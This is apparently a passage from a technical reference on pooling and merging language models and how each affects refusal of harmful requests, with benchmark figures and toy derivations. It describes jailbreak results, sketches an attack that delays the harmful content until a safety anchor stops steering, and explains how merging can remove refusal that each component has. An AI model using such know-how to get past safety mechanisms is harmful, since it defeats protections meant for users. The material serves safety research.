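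For the safety test, Shi and colleagues trained two copies of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, on pairs of answers from the BeaverTails dataset. One copy learned from labels showing which answer was better, and the other from labels showing which was safer. Two reward models then scored responses to 200 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Shifting weight between the two copies traded helpfulness against harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the pool was usually more harmless than the merged models. Retraining a model for each weighting did slightly better than pooling.

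The researchers repeated the test with components trained under penalties other than KL divergence. These penalties require different pooling rules, two of which use an average that is closer to the smallest probability than the geometric mean is. For probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 with equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.022, and one of these rules gives 0.004. Such a rule comes closer to giving each component a veto. Pooling generally beat merging under these penalties too.

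*PARM* (2025) reports a separate run of the same comparison, again with Alpaca-7B but with 1,500 test prompts and eleven weightings. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region that the trade-off curve encloses. Pooling scored 89.96, against 69.79 for weight averaging. Pooling also followed the requested weights more closely, scoring 2.15 against 1.40 on a measure that multiplies the weights by the rewards. A single guiding model trained for all weightings at once had the highest hypervolume, 113.38.

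### The 12.8% gain

The most quoted figure from Shi and colleagues comes from an assistant task. They tuned three copies of a Llama-2-7B model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined them with equal weights. The last row of this table, calculated from the components' published scores, gives the expected result of an arithmetic mixture, which picks one component at random for each response.

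| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-linear pool | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| One component at random | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The 12.8% is the relative difference between 0.39 and 0.44. This difference is small compared with the range of the components' scores (−1.15 to 1.91), and picking a component at random would achieve almost half of the difference.

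The pool and the merged model differ much more in their individual scores than in their averages. At all ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried, the pool was more harmless and less helpful than the merged model. One possible reason is that a log-linear pool favours outputs on which its components agree, and the harmlessness and humour models partly agree. Each scores above zero on the other's measure, while the helpfulness model scores below zero on both. When helpfulness had most of the weight, the merged model had the higher weighted score.

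The same weights therefore produce different balances under the two methods, so comparing the methods at equal weights can mislead. With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness, 0.2 on harmlessness and 0.4 on humour, the pool matched the equal-weight merged model's helpfulness score of 0.49, but scored much higher on humour (0.91 against 0.46) and lower on harmlessness (0.10 against 0.22).

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) later found a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness, using GPT-4 to judge responses to prompts from a safety dataset. Models pooled with multi-objective decoding did well on harmlessness, but their answers were not useful. A competing method, which maximises one goal while keeping the other above a threshold, raised the win-or-tie rate on helpfulness by 22.3%.

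In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that pooled logits depend heavily on the quality of the component models, and that merging weights controls the output less directly because so much computation lies between the weights and the text. The paper proposes merging the models first and then steering the merged model's logits with a second merged model.

Harmlessness scores and refusal rates measure different things. At equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, the guiding model from *PARM* answered a request about insurance fraud with steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, the first of which was to file accurate claims. A reward model can give such an answer a middling score, but researchers studying refusal have to decide whether it withholds the requested help.

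### Pooling three Tülu models

Shi and colleagues also pooled three finished models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other on general feedback. Models of different sizes cannot be merged by averaging their weights, so this test has no merged model for comparison.

The safety measure was Toxigen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text. Alone, the coding model scored 5, the safety model 0 and the feedback model 1.1. The table compares the pooled scores with the weighted average of these three scores, which is the expected score of an arithmetic mixture.

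| Weights (coding, safety, feedback) | Toxigen, pooled | Toxigen, weighted average | Coding score, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 21.95 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 35.37 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.58 | 3.9 | 45.12 |

All three pools were far less toxic than the average of their components, even when the safety model had only a tenth of the weight. This result is expected if toxic continuations are very unlikely under at least one component and the components agree on harmless ones. The third pool also scored higher than the coding model on coding (45.12 against 41.68), so it became less toxic without losing that skill. However, the equal-weight pool scored lower on coding than any of its components.

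The result may not carry over to refusal. A model can avoid toxic text by continuing with any harmless sentence, and the component models probably have many likely harmless continuations in common. Safe and unsafe models share fewer likely responses to a harmful request.

### When the components are imperfect

The case for pooling tuned models assumes that each component is the ideal model for its reward and KL penalty. Shi and colleagues prove a bound for components that fall short. Suppose that, for every response, each component's log-probability is within L of the ideal model's. Suppose also that the KL divergence of the reference from each component, and from each ideal model, is at most C. Then the pool's performance on the weighted reward, after the KL penalty, is within

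2 × e^C × L

of the best possible. With C at 1 this is about 5.4L, but with C at 5 it is almost 300L, so the guarantee is useful only when tuning has moved the models very little.

The first assumption also limits how far the pool's refusal rate can be from the ideal pool's, and this limit does not involve C (a derivation for this reference, not a published result). If every log-probability is off by at most L, the sum of the geometric means over all refusals changes by a factor of at most e^L, as does the sum over all other responses. The pool's refusal log-odds are therefore within 2L of the ideal pool's. For example, if the ideal pool's log-odds are +3 (a 95% refusal rate) and L is 0.5, the actual pool refuses at least 88% of the time.

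However, L must cover the worst case over complete responses, and errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token over 300 tokens can make L equal to 3, which would allow the refusal rate to fall from 95% to 5%. Both bounds also describe a response-level pool, but the experiments chose tokens one at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may degrade performance.

### Lending refusal to a specialist

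Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured refusal directly. Their method, AlignBeam, uses a small safety-tuned chat model, the anchor, to guide the opening of another model's answers. In the main experiment, the anchor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, guided five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: three specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two general pretrained models. Four used a different vocabulary from the anchor's, so the software had to convert the anchor's tokens into text and then into the other model's tokens.

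AlignBeam works in three stages:

1. It combines the two models' probabilities for the first token and keeps the three best candidates.
2. It extends each candidate for a few more tokens (to a total of six in most runs), choosing the most likely token under the combined probabilities each time.
3. The guided model finishes all three answers alone, and a small judge model returns the safest.

The combined probability is a weighted average, α times the anchor's probability plus (1 − α) times the guided model's, so the method is a version of the arithmetic mixture rather than a log-linear pool. But it assigns zero probability to any token outside the anchor's 50 most likely, so only the anchor, which is the safe model, can rule out a token.

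With α at 0.5, average refusal across the five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. In a mode that omits the judge and uses less compute, the mathematics specialist's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The default mode took about five times as long as running the guided model alone.

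Refusal of harmless requests also rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the pretrained models, the refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on the hard part of OR-Bench, from 10% to 26% on a second set, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest. Some XSTest prompts are harmful, so part of that last increase is correct behaviour.

These figures count a response as a refusal if it contains one of about two dozen phrases, a list that includes "I cannot" but not "I can't". When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, phrase matching found refusals on only 7.1% of AdvBench, while a judge model rated 99.6% of the responses safe. Safety ratings can overstate how often pretrained models refuse, because judges correctly rate incoherent answers as harmless. The average share of AdvBench responses that the judge rated safe rose from 66.5% to 97.2%, a smaller gain than the one measured by phrase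 matching.

### Which part of AlignBeam does the work

Chawla and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method in tests on Llama-3.1-8B:

| | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |
| Without the judge | 97.9% | 81.4% | Not reported |
| Untuned anchor | 69.4% | 52.1% | 25.4% |
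| Beam priming only (α = 0.85) | 30.4% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| Fixed refusal opening, no anchor | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% |

Refusal rose slightly without the judge, so the judge did not cause the gain. It mainly reduced refusal on XSTest, by 6.4 points.

The result for the untuned anchor, the pretrained version of the same Qwen model, is harder to interpret because it still raised AdvBench refusal by 52 points. Chawla and colleagues attribute this gain to the beam search, which compares several candidate openings. But "beam priming" alone, which picks the candidates without the mixed steps that follow, added only 13 points. More likely, the pretrained anchor already refuses, as a related pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of AdvBench on its own. If so, the comparison with the untuned anchor understates how much of the gain comes from mixing in a model that refuses.

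Three mixed steps brought AdvBench refusal to 92.7%, and twenty brought it to 97.3%. This result and the last row of the table both fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens. In that row, starting every answer with a stock refusal, without a second model, worked about as well as AlignBeam and caused only slightly more refusal of harmless requests.

The mathematics specialist was an exception. After six mixed tokens, it would open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to twenty tokens for this model, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The guided model writes the rest of the answer alone, so opening with a refusal helps only if it has learned to continue refusals.

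AdvBench refusal was 41.2% with an anchor weight of 0.10, 81.0% at 0.25, 94.4% at 0.50 and 93.5% at 0.75, so most of the change came well below equal weighting. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If the anchor gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.95, and the pretrained model's most likely opening has a probability of 0.2, the refusal opening becomes the most likely once the anchor's weight exceeds 0.17. If the other model instead gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.9, that threshold rises to 0.49. A specialist that complies confidently would therefore need a higher anchor weight than a pretrained model with no clear preference.

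Refusal on OR-Bench stayed between 17.8% and 20.2% at all four weights. In this setup, lowering the weight weakened protection against harmful requests but hardly reduced needless refusals.

Chawla and colleagues did not compare AlignBeam with an ordinary log-linear pool. Two of the methods they did compare it with, proxy tuning and contrastive decoding, combine log-probabilities but subtract one model's from another's, which gives the subtracted model a negative weight. With Qwen2.5-7B as the guided model and its chat version as the anchor, a judge rated 98.2% of AlignBeam's HarmBench responses safe, compared with 95.8% for contrastive decoding and 88.6% for proxy tuning.

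### Two chat models and jailbreaks

A smaller experiment by Chawla and colleagues comes closest to testing two complete chat models. They applied AlignBeam, with the same Qwen anchor, to the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to a version of it fine-tuned on wealth-management conversations. The table shows the share of responses that judges rated safe. Sorry-Bench is a broad set of unsafe requests, and WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreaks.

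| | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama chat model alone | 95.2% | 83.6% | 62.2% |
| With the Qwen anchor | 95.2% | 86.1% | 52.0% |
| Wealth-management version alone | 95.2% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
| With the Qwen anchor | 98.2% | 85.0% | 62.9% |

On plain harmful requests, adding a second safe model did not reduce safety, and it reversed the drop that fine-tuning had caused on Sorry-Bench. Against jailbreaks, it made both models less safe. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the anchor disrupts the Llama model's reasoning about long prompts. The anchor may also be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the Llama model, in which case mixing it in would probably lower safety. The five models in the main experiment gave safe responses to only 26% to 41% of WildJailbreak prompts when guided by the anchor.

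The paper gives two phrase-matching rates for the Llama chat model with the anchor on AdvBench, 35.6% in one place and 99.0% in another, so the judges' ratings are more reliable here.

In the main experiment, average refusal on WildJailbreak rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. These prompts spread the harmful request over several sentences, and the anchor influences only the first few tokens of the answer. The jailbreaks were written for other models. The study included no attacks designed for the combined system, such as asking for an answer that starts with harmless text and becomes harmful only after the anchor has stopped contributing.

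### How far apart the two pools are

Multi-objective decoding multiplies probabilities and AlignBeam averages them, so the practical difference between the two rules matters. Balsubramani measured it on next-token distributions from GPT-2, over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The pooled distributions came from giving one model different prompts, not from different models. Some sets of prompts paraphrased a question about Paris, and others were diverse prompts about the history of various countries.

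The measure is the weighted sum of KL divergences from the arithmetic mixture to the components, minus the same sum for the log-linear pool. This difference equals the KL divergence of the mixture from the pool, by the identity that defines the KL barycenter. It was at least 0.38 for the paraphrases and at most 0.13 for the diverse prompts. It is only 0.02 in the earlier example with refusal rates of 98% and 5%.

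If refusing and complying were the only options, a gap of 0.38 would separate a mixture that refuses 50% of the time from a pool that refuses either 86% or 14% of the time. A gap of 0.13 means that the probabilities the two rules give to any set of tokens differ by at most 25 percentage points, by Pinsker's inequality.

Balsubramani explains that paraphrases disagree more than unrelated prompts because some of the paraphrases led GPT-2 to predict "Paris" next and others "France". Safety-tuned models with different stock refusals disagree in a similar way.

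Agreement also varied greatly from token to token. Balsubramani gave ten prompts the same continuation and calculated the chance that ten independent draws, one per prompt, would match at each token. After "According", the draws almost always agreed on "to". At proper nouns and other content words, the chance of a match could fall below about two in a billion. A token-level pool divides out these differences.

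Whether the pooling rule affects quality depends on the task. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) also combines two prompts for one model to keep answers faithful to retrieved documents. The geometric form did slightly better than the arithmetic form on factuality and citations.

The difference between averaging and multiplying probabilities can be much larger when the models' vocabularies do not match. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) tested simple workarounds for this mismatch, which worked well overall with averaging but sometimes failed catastrophically with multiplication. This is plausibly because a token that one model cannot represent has a probability at or near zero under that model, which vetoes the token in the product. Extending AlignBeam to a true log-linear pool would therefore require more careful handling of vocabulary.

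All the safety experiments above combine models one token at a time, so they do not show whether response-level pooling would produce more refusals. A procedure from Wang and colleagues could test this. It draws several complete responses from one component, scores each by its weighted log-probability under all the models, and uses the scores to select one. The procedure subtracts 1 from the weight of the component that supplied the responses, because the sample already favours responses to which that component gives high probability. Responses drawn from the safety-tuned component would probably include refusals, but a small sample might contain no compliant answer to compare them with.

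## When averaging weights matches pooling outputs, and when it does not

Predictions about pools apply to a merged model only if it behaves like a pool. If the components differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the token-level log-linear pool. If they also differ in other layers, the merged model departs from the pool, and for small distances between the components the departure is proportional to the square of the distance. The departure can be negligible for closely related models, but merging distant ones can remove refusal behaviour that every component has.

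### The exact case

A language model usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to produce the logits. Suppose that the components share all their earlier layers, so that h is the same for each of them, and differ only in W. Merging them with weights w₁ to wₙ gives the logits

(w₁W₁ + … + wₙWₙ)h = w₁(W₁h) + … + wₙ(Wₙh)

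This is the weighted average of the components' logits.

Averaging logits is the same as log-linear pooling. A component's log-probability for a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and that total is the same for every token. The average of the log-probabilities therefore differs from the average of the logits by the same constant for every token, which doesn't change the softmax output. Applying softmax to the averaged logits gives the renormalised product of the components' probabilities, each raised to its pooling weight. This equivalence, which Shi and colleagues point out, holds for every prompt and at every step of generation, so a merged model that averages its components' logits has all the properties of a token-level pool, including its preference for generic openings.

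Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so few real merges meet this condition.

### The curvature correction

For two models that differ in any layer, let d be the first model's weights minus the second's. Give the first model a share w and the second 1 − w. Starting from the merged weights, moving by (1 − w)d leads to the first model and moving by −wd leads to the second. Any logit can be expanded around the merged weights:

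first model's logit = merged logit + (1 − w)s + ½(1 − w)²c + …

second model's logit = merged logit − ws + ½w²c + …

Here s is the slope of the logit along d and c is its curvature along d, meaning the second derivative. The pool multiplies the first line by w and the second by 1 − w, then adds them. The slope terms cancel, and the curvature terms add up to ½w(1 − w)c. Therefore

merged logit ≈ pooled logit − ½ w(1 − w) c

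As the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other, the logit traces a curve. The merged model's logit lies on this curve, while the pooled logit lies on the straight line joining the curve's ends. Where the curve is below the line, merging gives a lower logit than pooling.

The correction c grows with the square of the distance d between the models, so halving d cuts c to a quarter. The same formula applies to refusal log-odds. Curvature that is equal for all tokens has no effect, since it shifts every logit by the same amount.

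Evans, Etheridge and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection*, provide an indirect measurement of how much curvature matters. They merged versions of an image classifier tuned for four different tasks, choosing the merging coefficients so that the merged model's outputs matched those of the specialists. One version of the method treated the rest of the network as linear, and another used the real network. The table shows average accuracy as they merged weights in more of the network's twelve blocks:

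| Blocks merged | Treating the network as linear | Using the real network | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.0% | 86.8% | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 85.6% | 94.2% | 8.6 points |
| 12 | 79.8% | 91.8% | 12.0 points |

Evans and colleagues attribute the drop at twelve blocks to accumulating linearisation errors. Plain averaging also did worse with more blocks, falling from 83.9% to 78.7%, although the specialists improved from 95.2% to 98.4%.

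Negative weights enlarge the correction. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 with equal weights and −6 with weights of 3 and −2, which is 24 times as large in magnitude. In their safety experiment with two copies of Alpaca-7B, Shi and colleagues gave the copy tuned for safer answers a negative weight. The merged model still wrote sentences with weights of 2 and −1, but it repeated a single word with weights of 3 and −2 or anything more extreme. The pool stayed fluent even with weights of 5 and −4, though its answers became much more harmful. The formula is only approximate for weights this far outside the range from 0 to 1, but it gives a reason to expect the merge to break down before the pool, as it did.

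### A toy model of refusal

A model with only two weights shows how large the difference can be (the model and its numbers are invented for this reference). Let the refusal log-odds for a harmful request be

ab − 3

The weight a controls how strongly the network detects harm, and b controls how strongly detection leads to refusal. Multiplying the two means that refusal needs both. The curvature formula is exact for this model and simplifies to

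merged log-odds = pooled log-odds − w(1 − w) × (difference in a) × (difference in b)

With equal shares, it gives these refusal rates:

| Components (a, b) | Refusal rate of each | Log-linear pool | Merged model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) and (0, 0) | 99.8% and 4.7% | 82% | 32% |
| (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | 99.8% and 99.8% | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 4.7% and 4.7% | 4.7% | 32% |
| (3.2, 2.9) and (2.9, 3.1) | 99.8% and 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

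The first row combines a safety-tuned model with an untuned one. Merging halves both weights to 1.5, so their product falls from 9 to 2.25. The pool averages log-odds of 6 and −3 to get 1.5, but the merged model's log-odds are −0.75. For the merged model to refuse half the time, the safety-tuned model needs a 58% share, compared with 33% in the pool.

The two models in the second row behave identically, because negating both weights leaves their product unchanged. Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), which keeps nothing that either model learned.

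Merging can also increase refusal. In the third row, one component has learned to detect harm and the other to act on detection, and neither refuses much alone. The merged model has some of both skills, so it refuses more than either component. Pooling cannot do this when there are only two possible outputs, because the pooled log-odds always lie between those of the components.

The last row resembles the case of two specialists that inherited refusal from a common base. Their weights are so close that the correction is only 0.015, and merging does as well as pooling.

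### Symmetries in real networks

Real networks have the same sign ambiguity as the second row. An attention layer sets the weight on each earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, each computed with its own matrix. Reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves the product unchanged. But merging the original and reversed versions equally sets both matrices to zero, so the layer gives every earlier token the same weight.

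Shi and colleagues compared merging and pooling on two versions of the language model T5-Large, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. The two methods initially performed about equally well. The researchers then reversed the signs of some weight matrices in the last two layers of one version, and merging did noticeably worse. Pooling was unaffected because it depends only on outputs, which the reversal left unchanged. This was a deliberate stress test, as ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes and is unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices.

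Networks trained from scratch may also have equivalent units in different positions. Suppose the toy model had two hidden units, each with its own a and b, and added their products before subtracting 3. If one component has (3, 3) in the first unit and (0, 0) in the second, and the other component has the reverse, both refuse 99.8% of the time. Averaging their weights gives (1.5, 1.5) in each unit, so the merged model's log-odds of refusing are 1.5 and it refuses 82% of the time.

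Merging weights and pooling outputs give different results even when software first reorders one network's units to match the other's. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) compared the two this way in *BUMP*, using pairs of image classifiers trained from different starting points. Each classifier was about 95.0% accurate. Averaging their logits raised accuracy to 95.8%, while merging their weights, with the best share chosen on separate data, raised it only to 95.2%. Other logit mixtures also matched the equal-weight pool's probabilities much more closely than the merged classifiers did.

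Kiss and colleagues also checked whether a merged classifier adopts the predictions of its second component. They moved one network's weights a tenth of the way towards another's and looked at the images on which this corrected an error. On average, the second network's top prediction matched the new answer for 40.7 of these images, compared with 39.3 for an unrelated network. The improvement therefore owed little to the second network's predictions, which a log-linear pool would use directly.

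### Safe components and unsafe merges

Components that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model when their weights are merged. The risk bound rules this out for a log-linear pool whose components behave alike. In the second row of the toy table, each component complies with 0.25% of harmful requests. Their outputs are identical, so their affinity is 1 and the pool also complies with 0.25%, whereas the merged model complies with 95%.

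No bound based only on the components' outputs can hold for merging in general, because two models with identical outputs can have different weights, and the merged model depends on the weights. Testing the components therefore cannot replace testing the merged model.

### Is refusal especially exposed?

A few internal directions account for much of a model's refusal behaviour, so refusal might be more sensitive to curvature than other behaviours are. The toy model supports arguments both for and against this.

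Refusal seems to involve more than one step, since models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If only one component has learned both steps, an equal merge halves each step, and their combined effect falls to a quarter, or to an eighth if there are three such steps.

However, components with a common pretrained base may already share the first step, as Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest. If every component detects harm equally well and safety tuning changes only the second step, as with (3, 3) and (3, 0) in the toy model, the difference in a is zero. The curvature correction is then also zero, and the merged model and the pool both refuse 82% of the time.

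Models that were safety-tuned separately pose another risk, because they may both refuse but carry the refusal signal along different directions. An equal merge sends the signal at half strength along each direction and also responds to each at half strength. If the cosine between the directions is k, the merged model keeps (1 + k)/2 of the signal. When the directions are at right angles, it keeps only half, as with the two mismatched units. Models that inherited refusal from the same base model avoid this problem as long as fine-tuning leaves the shared direction roughly in place.

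Having few directions does not in itself create curvature. If ten parallel directions each carried a tenth of the signal, halving both steps would leave a quarter of the total, just as it does with one direction. But a behaviour that depends on one direction has no backup if that direction is lost, as the deletion test on OLMo-3 showed for refusal.

Merging can damage other abilities just as badly. In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) merged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one specialised in mathematics and the other in science. Each solved 95% to 96% of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. Five existing merging methods produced models that solved only 24% to 27%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to severe repetition, which was rare in the original models. Yet the same merged models scored 74% to 78% on a harder mathematics competition,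 about the same as the originals. Some of these methods do more than average weights, so curvature may be only part of the cause.

A direct test for refusal would compare a merged model's refusal log-odds at the first token with the weighted average of its component models' log-odds on the same prompts. The difference would measure the combined effect of curvature and any higher-order terms.

### Rewarded soups and a counterexample

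The main argument that averaging weights should work for tuned language models comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. A rewarded soup is a linear average of models that start from the same weights and then undergo reinforcement learning with different rewards. The argument rests on two working hypotheses:

1. On every reward, the merged model scores at least as well as the weighted average of its components' scores.
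2. The merged models, taken over all possible shares, are Pareto-optimal. No other model trained by the same procedure can beat one of them on one reward without doing worse on another.

If the second hypothesis holds, then for any weighted combination of the rewards, some merge is the best available model.

The first hypothesis sets a fairly low standard, since an arithmetic mixture always meets it, but the toy model can still fall short. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the components in the first row average 52%, while the merged model scores 32%.

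Rame and colleagues tested the hypotheses with versions of LLaMA-7B on tasks including summarising, answering technical questions and acting as a helpful assistant. The merged models scored above the straight line between their components' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. They also came close to models retrained for each combination of two rewards. Measured by distance from an ideal trade-off, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for retraining on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

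Their theoretical support covers a simplified case in which the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights and curve along the same axes. They consider this simplification reasonable when the weights stay close together, and show that averaging weights then approximates averaging predictions. Starting from the same pretrained model helps keep the weights close. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

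Shi and colleagues proved that the claim of optimality does not hold in general. Their counterexample has three possible outputs and three components, each tuned with a KL penalty to prefer a different output. The components' logits are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each component produces its nonzero logit by multiplying two weights, both equal to 1, which occupy different positions from those the other components use. A merge with shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ therefore has logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

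Suppose the three rewards have weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The ideal logits are (0, 1/3, 2/3), or the same numbers plus a constant. The log-linear pool produces them exactly. To match them, a merged model would need shares of at least √0, √(1/3) and √(2/3). These add to about 1.39, but the shares must sum to 1, so no merge can produce the ideal logits.

The practical loss in this example is small. Using the reward weights as merging shares gives output probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with the ideal 23%, 32% and 45%. The theorem proves only that failures exist, not that they are common or severe. Shi and colleagues add that even when an optimal merge exists, its shares may differ from the reward weights. A developer who wants a particular balance between helpfulness and safety may therefore have to find the shares by testing.

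### Why TIES, DARE and summed task vectors are not pools

Linear averaging matches a pool when the models differ only in their final layer. Several other merging methods do not match any pool with fixed pooling weights, even in that case.

Adding task vectors at full strength comes closest. If the models differ only in the final layer, the merged logits are the base's logits plus the sum of the components' changes. This is the same as adding tilts. With two or more components, it gives the base a negative exponent, so the result is not a pool.

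When the models differ in other layers, adding task vectors is not even equivalent to adding tilts. Suppose a toy base model has weights of (0, 0), and two components each have weights of (1.5, 1.5), which raise the log-odds of refusal by 2.25 to give 32% refusal. Adding both tilts to the base gives log-odds of 1.5, or 82% refusal. Adding both task vectors gives weights of (3, 3) and 99.8% refusal, because each component's weights also multiply the other's.

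TIES makes a separate choice at each weight. Suppose that the logit of a refusal token depends on two weights in the final layer. The safety component changes both by 2, while the mathematics component changes the first by −3 and leaves the second unchanged. The sign vote at the first weight is negative, because −3 is larger in magnitude than 2, so TIES keeps −3 there and 2 at the second weight. The merged logit then matches the mathematics component's on a prompt that activates only the first weight, and the safety component's on a prompt that activates only the second. The implied pooling weight on the safety component therefore depends on the prompt, and is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

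DARE preserves each task vector on average, so if the models differ only in the final layer, the average logits over many random draws are the same as without DARE. But a user normally makes one draw and keeps it. If DARE drops 90% of the entries, the standard deviation of a logit change is 30% of its size when the change is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and 3% when it is the sum of 10,000. The errors also vary from prompt to prompt, so no fixed set of pooling weights reproduces them. In a network with several layers, even the average over many draws can differ from the original logits, because logits depend nonlinearly on the weights. Experiments are needed to measure how much refusal survives TIES and DARE in practice.

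### Choosing merged weights by their outputs

Instead of averaging weights and hoping that the outputs follow, developers can choose the merged weights according to how they affect the outputs. An early example is Fisher merging, introduced by Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. The Fisher information of a weight, F, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight. If the weight changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½Fδ². Fisher merging sets each weight to

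(λ₁F₁θ₁ + … + λₙFₙθₙ) / (λ₁F₁ + … + λₙFₙ)

where θᵢ is the weight's value in component i, Fᵢ its Fisher information there and λᵢ the component's share. This is the value that minimises the weighted sum of the approximate divergences, ignoring interactions between weights. If a weight is 1.0 in a safety model with Fisher information of 9, and 0 in another model with Fisher information of 1, an equal merge gives 0.9 instead of 0.5.

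For small changes, the two directions of KL divergence are approximately equal. Fisher merging would therefore approximate the network closest to the log-linear pool if every model's Fisher information came from the same prompts. Matena and Raffel measured it on each model's own training data, so a mathematics model's Fisher information shows which weights matter for mathematics but may miss those that matter for refusing harmful requests.

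They derived the method differently, by treating each model as a Gaussian distribution over possible weights and looking for weights that are likely under all of them. Plain averaging is the special case in which every weight is equally uncertain. In *Information-Geometric Perspectives on Merging Variational Foundation Models*, Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues connect Fisher merging to the log-linear pool of such Gaussians. This pool combines distributions over weights, not outputs, so it does not provide the risk bound for outputs. It can also peak at weights that are unlikely under every component, as when Gaussians centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3) merge at (0, 0).

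In Matena and Raffel's tests on three text-classification datasets, Fisher merging of five versions of the language model BERT beat plain weight averaging and roughly matched averaging their output probabilities. It did much less well when Evans and colleagues recently merged eight specialised versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Fisher merging averaged 61.0% accuracy and plain averaging 56.5%, while the specialists averaged 94.7% on their own tasks. Output-space projection, the method Evans and colleagues propose, reached 92.4%.

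Output-space projection fits a separate multiplier for each row of a task vector. In these experiments, it uses 200 examples per task and minimises either a KL divergence or the squared difference between the merged model's outputs and the specialists'. Each row of a final layer produces the logit of one token, so applying the method there would give every token its own pooling weights.

*DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) fits fewer numbers, either one coefficient per task vector or one for each layer of each task vector. The coefficients are chosen to minimise the KL divergence, or a symmetric variant called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the merged model and each specialist. Merged pairs of small classification models kept 99.2% of the specialists' performance on average, compared with 88.5% for plain averaging. As few as 25 examples were enough to beat merging methods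 that use no data.

Unlike a pool, these methods give each prompt one model to imitate, because they compare the merged model with each specialist only on that specialist's own task. If one component is a safety expert and its examples are harmful requests, the fit pulls the merged model towards the expert's full refusal rate, whereas a pool would dilute it. If the examples include no harmful requests, nothing in the fit protects refusal. Touayouch and colleagues describe an ideal called weight disentanglement, which also requires the merged model to behave like the base on inputs outside every task, but their fitting procedure does not check those inputs. A developer who wants to preserve inherited refusal could add harmful requests to the examples, with the original chat model as the model to imitate.

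Lin and colleagues also propose SCF-RKL, a method that uses KL divergence to compare the models' weights rather than their outputs. It applies softmax to groups of weights in each model and calculates the divergence between the results. If the models differed only by a constant added to every weight in a group, this divergence would be zero, although their outputs could differ. The method scores each weight by multiplying the divergence by the size of the weight's change between the models. It then copies the weights with unusually high scores from the second model into the first and leaves the rest unchanged.

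Despite this weak link to outputs, SCF-RKL did well in the experiments. Its merge of the mathematics and science models solved 95.2% of GSM8K, with a repetition rate of about 0.2%. Lin and colleagues also merged a safety-tuned model with a reasoning model, both derived from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The merged model scored better than both components on all seven safety benchmarks. A merged model can therefore be safer than either component, as in the third row of the toy table, but we cannot tell from the scores whether the models combined complementary skills in that way.

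## Refusal rates after merging specialist models

Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, were the first to warn that merging can spread unsafe behaviour. They tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models inherited both expertise and misalignment from their components.

Some merging methods choose each component model's share by testing merges on example data, which usually cover only the specialists' subjects. Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as another skill to preserve. They generated synthetic safety examples as well as examples from each subject, then optimised the merge on both. The method still needs a component that refuses, because changing the shares can only draw on refusal behaviour that the components already have.

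### Five specialists, one trained for safety

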